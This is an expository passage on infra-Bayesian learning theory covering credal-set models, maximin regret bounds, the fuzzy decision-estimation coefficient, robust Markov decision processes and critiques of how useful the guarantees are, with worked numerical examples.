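Each of Appel and Kosoy's models M assigns a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes to every action a, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An environment is *consistent* with M, and M is a true model of it, if the distribution of the next outcome belongs to M(a) after every history and for every action a. The environment may pick a different distribution from the set in every round and may respond to what the agent did earlier. One of their examples is a robot that works around people. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it moves, but the model can give only a set of distributions for people's behaviour, which may depend on how the robot has treated them.

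Let V(M) be the model's maximin value, the highest lower expectation of any action under M. The agent's regret against M over T rounds is

T·V(M) − (expected total payoff),

calculated in whichever environment consistent with M makes this difference largest.

Several models can be true at once. Suppose an agent plays one of two machines in each round. The left machine always pays 0.55, and the right one pays 0.6 on odd rounds and 0.8 on even rounds. The agent's class contains three models:

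| Left machine pays | Right machine pays | Maximin value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| at least 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| anything from 0 to 1 | at least 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three are true, so an agent with low regret against each of them must average nearly 0.6 or more. In general, low regret against every model in the class guarantees nearly the highest maximin value among the true models, without the agent having to work out which models are true. The agent is not guaranteed the right machine's average reward of 0.7, because no model in the class implies it.

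The agent also doesn't automatically benefit from combining two true models. In the insurance example, consider an action whose reward is 1 if a happens and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows only that p(c) = 0.02, the action's lower expectation is 0, since a might never happen. If it knows only that p(a) = p(b), the lower expectation is also 0, since c might always happen. The two facts together guarantee 0.49, but the agent can count on this only if its class also contains the combined model. Twenty such facts can be combined in about a million ways. The estimator's error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so including every combination adds only 20·ln 2 ≈ 14 to the bound, but the agent then has to compute with about a million models.

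### Why hindsight is the wrong benchmark

Researchers in adversarial learning usually compare an agent with the best single action in hindsight. That standard is unattainable in practice here, because one "action" may be a policy for a whole episode of many steps. Suppose an episode consists of 20 presses of a left or right button, and the reward at the end is 1 for one secret sequence and 0 for all others. There are about a million sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only the sequence tried. The agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find the secret sequence, and each failure earns it 1 less than someone who knew the sequence would get. With 30 presses, it needs about half a billion episodes.

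Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Tian and colleagues showing that, in some families of problems, this kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length. Regret against the maximin value avoids this difficulty. A model that allows any reward has a maximin value of 0, so an agent that fails to guess the secret has no regret relative to that value.

### Where averaging comes back

An agent with many hypotheses also has to decide how much regret against one is worth accepting to reduce its regret against another. Appel and Kosoy limit the largest regret over the whole class. Gelb's sequence of essays, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, also covers the kind of agent in the meteor example, with a weight wₖ on each credal set Kₖ. That agent picks the policy with the highest value of

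Σₖ wₖ·(lower expectation of utility over Kₖ).

Its uncertainty has three layers: weights on the sets, the worst case within each set, and ordinary probabilities within each member of a set.

Averaging over the hypotheses does not reduce the agent's beliefs to a single distribution. Suppose the probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.4 under one hypothesis and between 0.7 and 0.9 under another, and each hypothesis has a weight of 1/2. A ticket that pays 1 on heads then has an average lower expectation of 0.45 and an average upper expectation of 0.65, so the agent values it as if its credal set were the interval between those numbers. Without weights on the hypotheses, the interval would run from 0.2 to 0.9.

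Even so, readers of Gelb's sequence asked what could justify assigning probabilities to the agent's hypotheses if the truth lies outside them and has no probability. One accepted the reasons for the two inner layers but thought it odd to treat the choice of hypothesis as random and then assume the worst within the chosen hypothesis. Kosoy answered that although the exact truth is outside the class, the class probably contains a coarser description of it that still rules out a lot. One could start with a prior over complete descriptions that are too complex to use, replace each with a manageable set that contains it, and give the set that description's weight.

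She also offered a reading in which the weights determine how strictly the agent limits its regret against each hypothesis, and need not be beliefs. Regret against a hypothesis under the prior is the gap between its maximin value and the policy's lower expectation, so it can't be negative. If the weighted average regret is r, the regret against hypothesis k, which has weight wₖ, is therefore at most r/wₖ. With an average of 0.0001 per round and a weight of 1/1000, that is at most 0.1 per round. A smaller weight allows more regret, which makes sense for complex hypotheses because they take longer to learn.

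This second reading seems safer, since several sets can be true at once. The weights matter less in the long run. A class is *learnable* if choosing one policy for each time horizon can make the average regret per round against every hypothesis go to zero as the horizon grows. If a countable class is learnable, the policies that maximize the weighted sum achieve this for any positive weights. For a short horizon or a single decision, the weights can still change what the agent does.

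Some readers wanted to use credal sets over the hypotheses as well as within them. Kosoy replied that the theory allows this, and that averaging over hypotheses and taking the worst one are both special cases of it. Pathak instead suggested keeping ordinary environments as the hypotheses and using a credal set to describe the agent's uncertainty about which is true. Kosoy objected that this does nothing about non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. Each hypothesis would still be a complete description of the environment, and a guarantee for every environment in the class would not cover one outside it.

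### Deciding what to try

An agent should choose actions that either pay well or help it find out which models are wrong. The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how well it can do this. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, use it to find nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret when each model assigns a single distribution to each action. For a class C, an estimate M̂ of the environment and a number ε > 0, one version is

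dec(C, M̂) = min over p of max over M in C of [V(M) − average payoff under M],

where p is a distribution over the agent's actions and both averages are over actions drawn from p. The maximum covers only models close to the estimate, which means that the average squared Hellinger distance between M̂(a) and M(a) is at most ε². The agent's observations barely distinguish these models from its estimate, so it needs low regret against all of them. Any other model would soon reveal itself through outcomes that don't fit the estimate.

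Appel and Kosoy make three changes for models that assign sets:

- The distance runs from the estimate to the nearest member of M(a), so it is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the set.
- The average payoff is the one under the estimate, because regret depends on what the agent actually gets and not on the model's worst case. The estimator's limit on optimism covers the gap between the estimated and the actual payoff.
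- The cutoff is gradual. A model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half the weight.

The result is the *fuzzy* coefficient. If μ gives the models weights that total at most one, it is

min over p of max over μ of Σ μ(M)·[V(M) − average payoff under M̂],

where μ must satisfy Σ μ(M)·(average squared distance from M̂ to M) ≤ ε².

For example, suppose action A always pays 0.5, and the agent's estimate is that action B pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. One model has no restriction on B, so its maximin value is 0.5. Under the other, B pays 1 with probability at least 0.9, which gives a maximin value of 0.9. The squared distance from the estimate to the second model's set for B is about 0.155. If the agent chooses B with probability q, the quantity it has to minimize is

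0.1·q + 0.4·(the smaller of 1 and ε²/(0.155·q)).

The term 0.1·q is the estimated loss from trying B, and the rest is what the agent could lose if B is better than it thinks.

| Probability of trying B | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.100 |

An agent that never tries B can't tell the models apart and risks the full 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the best choice is to try B about half the time. With ε = 0.01, the agent needs to try B only about one time in twenty, because even rare trials would reveal a model at that distance.

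### From estimates to decisions

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, *Estimations to Decisions*, adapts an earlier one by Foster and colleagues. It needs an estimator whose accumulated squared distance from any true model is at most β with probability at least 1 − δ. For the betting-market estimator with N models, β = ln(2N/δ). In each of T rounds, the algorithm

1. gets an estimate for every action,
2. drops every model whose accumulated squared distance from the past estimates exceeds β,
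3. finds the distribution over actions that achieves the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient for the remaining models, with ε² = β/T, and
4. draws an action from it and gives the outcome to the estimator.

Let dec be the largest value of the fuzzy coefficient for any estimate, and α the estimator's bound on optimism. The regret against every model in the class is then at most

2T·dec + α + 2Tδ.

Suppose a class of 1,000 models has a coefficient of at most ε. With a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 and ε about 0.0038. The three terms are about 7,600, 5,400 and 2,000, so the agent's expected average payoff is within about 0.015 of the best maximin value of any true model. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the gap is about 0.14.

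The estimate is an ordinary distribution for each action, as in averaging. But when choosing an action, the agent also allows for every model that its observations have not yet ruled out, rather than just taking the action with the best estimated payoff.

How fast the coefficient shrinks with ε largely determines how fast regret grows. Leaving aside the estimator's errors and logarithmic factors, Appel and Kosoy compare three cases:

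| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret grows at most like | Regret grows at least like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε | T^(1/2) | (the theorem does not apply) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds leave a gap that Foster, Golowich and Han nearly closed for ordinary models. Even with this gap, the bounds show when learning is possible at a reasonable rate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, an algorithm can achieve regret that grows like T raised to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this.

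### Bandits with linear constraints

In a *bandit* problem, such as the one with the two machines, the agent repeatedly picks an action, and only what it has learned carries over between rounds. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a version with credal sets. Each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space, and the point determines linear equations that the distribution of outcomes must satisfy. For example, "a is k times as likely as b", with k unknown, becomes the equation p(a) − k·p(b) = 0.

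Kosoy's bound on regret was of order

Z²·(1/s + 1)·R·√(WT),

up to logarithmic factors. Here W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values, R measures how well-conditioned the problem is, and s is the sine of an angle between the credal sets and the boundary of the space of all distributions. Appel and Kosoy replace Z² with Z, which matches the dependence on dimension in the classical theory of linear bandits. With 50 dimensions, that makes the bound 50 times smaller. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or outcomes, but both become weak if a set meets the boundary at a shallow angle.

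### Episodes with set-valued transitions

In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each of these distributions with a credal set. Let there be S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, with the process restarting after each episode. The agent chooses a policy for each episode and observes what happens at every step. Appel and Kosoy prove that, up to logarithmic factors, it can keep its regret to order

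H·√(S³AT), compared with H²·(SAT²)^(1/3) in the earlier work of Tian and colleagues.

Appel and Kosoy limit the total payoff of an episode but Tian and colleagues do not, which accounts for one factor of H in the older bound. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means more than 40 million episodes.

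The class of all robust decision processes is too large for Appel and Kosoy's estimator, so their proof replaces each process with a much vaguer, incomplete model. For each step and state, the vaguer model has one recommended action and requires that, under this action, the expected sum of the immediate payoff and a score for the next state be at least some constant. It doesn't restrict the outcomes of other actions. If the original process is a true model, so is the vaguer one, and low regret against the vaguer one implies low regret against the original. The agent can therefore secure the maximin value without learning the full set of possible transitions.

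Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. Tian and colleagues have an efficient one, but its regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. An efficient algorithm with √T regret exists for the case where the agent can see its opponent's actions, but here the opponent is nature, and the agent normally can't see its choice from the set. It is an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret without this information.

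### Making a detailed model coarser

Gelb's sequence shows how such processes can arise from a detailed model that the agent finds too complex to use. Her example is a conservation group responsible for a population of Sumatran tigers. If the group manages poaching, the yearly probability of local extinction is 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability is 0.2 when the parts of the population are poorly connected and 0.08 when they are better connected. The group can't easily measure the connections, so it can merge the two cases into a single state, "tigers present", in which doing nothing gives an extinction probability anywhere from 0.08 to 0.2.

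To find the maximin policy for a fixed number of years, the group works backwards from the last one, using the worst transition in the set each time. Suppose each year that starts with tigers is worth 1 and management costs 0.2:

| Years left | Manage this year | Do nothing this year, worst case | Maximin choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | do nothing |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.80 | do nothing |
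| 3 | 2.49 | 2.44 | manage |

With three years left, managing is worth 0.8 + 0.94 × 1.80 ≈ 2.49. A group that used the midpoint of the interval, 0.14, would do nothing for all three years.

Any policy that guarantees a certain value in the coarse process guarantees it in the detailed one too, because the coarse process allows everything that can happen in the detailed one. But planning with the coarse process leads to some caution that a better-informed group wouldn't need. If the extinction probability is really 0.08, the maximin policy is worth 2.60, while doing nothing throughout is worth 2.77.

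### Predictions that allow several answers

An agent can also learn hypotheses that specify which outcomes are possible but assign them no probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that may predict several labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose the true hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0 and every even-numbered bit can be either 0 or 1. Then the right prediction for an odd-numbered bit is {0}, and {0, 1} is always correct for an even-numbered one. The learner can't avoid mistakes by always predicting {0, 1}, because that is wrong for odd-numbered bits. It may not notice such a mistake, since it sees only the actual label and not which others were possible.

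Kosoy proves that, depending on the hypothesis class, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays constant, grows like √N or grows like N, up to logarithmic factors.

### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the first proof-of-concept agent that combines these layers with the infra-Bayesian update. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The program stores only the corners of the agent's set, since the lowest value always occurs at a corner and updating never creates new ones. It can average hypotheses with weights or take their union, and nest these operations in any order. If every hypothesis is a single distribution and the program takes no unions, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

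In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents, and in Newcomb's problem it learned to take only the closed box. An agent that maximizes its worst case ought to do well on a worst-case measure, so the first result is mainly a check that the method works as intended. The experiments don't test whether the method would work in an environment with many states, where the agent also has to plan ahead.

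### How much detail does a useful set need?

Matolcsi, who studied the theory during a research scholarship, doubts that these guarantees will be of much use in realistic environments. In *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023), he considers an agent that predicts a sequence of bits. Bit n is 1 if n is *square-free* (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and 0 otherwise, so every fourth bit is 0. If the agent's class contains the hypothesis "every fourth bit is 0 and the rest are free", low regret guarantees that it gets at least a quarter of the bits right.

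It doesn't guarantee that these are the fourth bits. The agent may always guess 1, which is right about 61% of the time, and get every fourth bit wrong forever. More detailed hypotheses raise the guarantee only slightly. If the class also contains the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, the guarantee rises to a third. Even a hypothesis that identified every 0 in the sequence but left the other bits free would guarantee only 39%.

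Kosoy replied in the comments that overall success matters more than success on particular bits, and that a wrong guess on a fourth bit might make other bits easier to predict. That is a fair reason not to require correct guesses in every environment. But in this environment guesses don't affect the bits, and an agent that guessed 0 on every fourth bit and 1 elsewhere would be right about 86% of the time.

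The underlying weakness is that an agent can waste any good luck that its models don't explain. Matolcsi's example is a hot stove. Suppose not touching the stove is worth 0.2 per round, and everything else in the environment adds between 0 and 0.8. If a model covers only the stove, its maximin value is 0.2. An agent can then touch the stove in every round as long as the rest of the environment has given it at least 0.3 per round on average, and stop if the average falls below that. It has low regret against the model, even though it knows that the stove burns.

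Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't behave this way. It would from time to time pick a hypothesis that fits the data and follow the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. This is probably true of most algorithms that anyone would want to build, but a regret bound alone doesn't rule out the exceptions. Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement that would, and found problems with the obvious candidates too. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough class may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out every way that doing so might help.

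One could try to close the gap with hypotheses about everything else, such as "events unrelated to the stove are worth at least 0.4 on average". Matolcsi asks what period the average should cover. For any fixed period, the hypothesis is false in an environment with longer and longer runs of bad luck, as with the coin whose blocks double in length. A hypothesis can instead restrict the running average since the start, as the credal set for that coin did. But tracking this average takes unlimited memory, so no process with finitely many states can express such a hypothesis.

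He therefore suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need hypotheses almost as detailed, and so almost as infeasible, as the complete descriptions they were meant to replace. Appel and Kosoy's proof is some evidence against this, because a recommended action and an inequality for each step and state contain far less information than a full description of the transitions. But the agent still needs a list of states, and the bound grows with their number. Merging states shortens the list, as with the tigers, but it also widens the credal sets and lowers the guarantee. Nobody has shown how many states an agent could merge in a realistic environment before the guarantee became worthless.

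Matolcsi also wrote in 2023 that he knew of no strong results about performance in general environments, and that most of the theorems would interest only people already working on the theory. Kosoy conceded that the bandit results concern very simple toy models, but thought they could lead to stronger bounds. The 2025 bound for episodic processes is a step in that direction, although it still assumes a small number of states and an agent with unlimited computing time.

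### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

These guarantees are of little use to an agent that can make an irreversible mistake. Suppose the agent's first choice between a left and a right button determines all later payoffs. In one environment, choosing left brings 1 in every round and choosing right brings 0, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. No policy has low regret in both environments, so a class that contains both is not learnable, whether the hypotheses are single environments or credal sets. Matolcsi treats this as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve.

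Kosoy thinks an agent can learn if there are no such traps. For example, if the class of hypotheses is finite and the world restarts after every episode, the agent can treat each hypothesis as one arm of a slot machine and use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits to pick an arm. It then follows the best policy for that hypothesis.

Suppose we put both button environments into one credal set. If the agent has a coin it can trust, the maximin value of this set is 1/2, and the agent achieves it by tossing the coin to choose a button. This removes the regret, but the agent still has an even chance of getting nothing forever.

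In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a true model's restrictions have to hold after every history. If one wrong action can ruin all later payoffs, every model that guarantees a positive payoff in each round is false. The regret bound is still correct, but it guarantees the agent nothing. The tiger example has this problem because local extinction is permanent. A group with only one population can't safely learn the extinction rate without management by leaving that population unmanaged for a few decades. The bounds for episodic processes would apply only if the tigers came back at the start of every episode.
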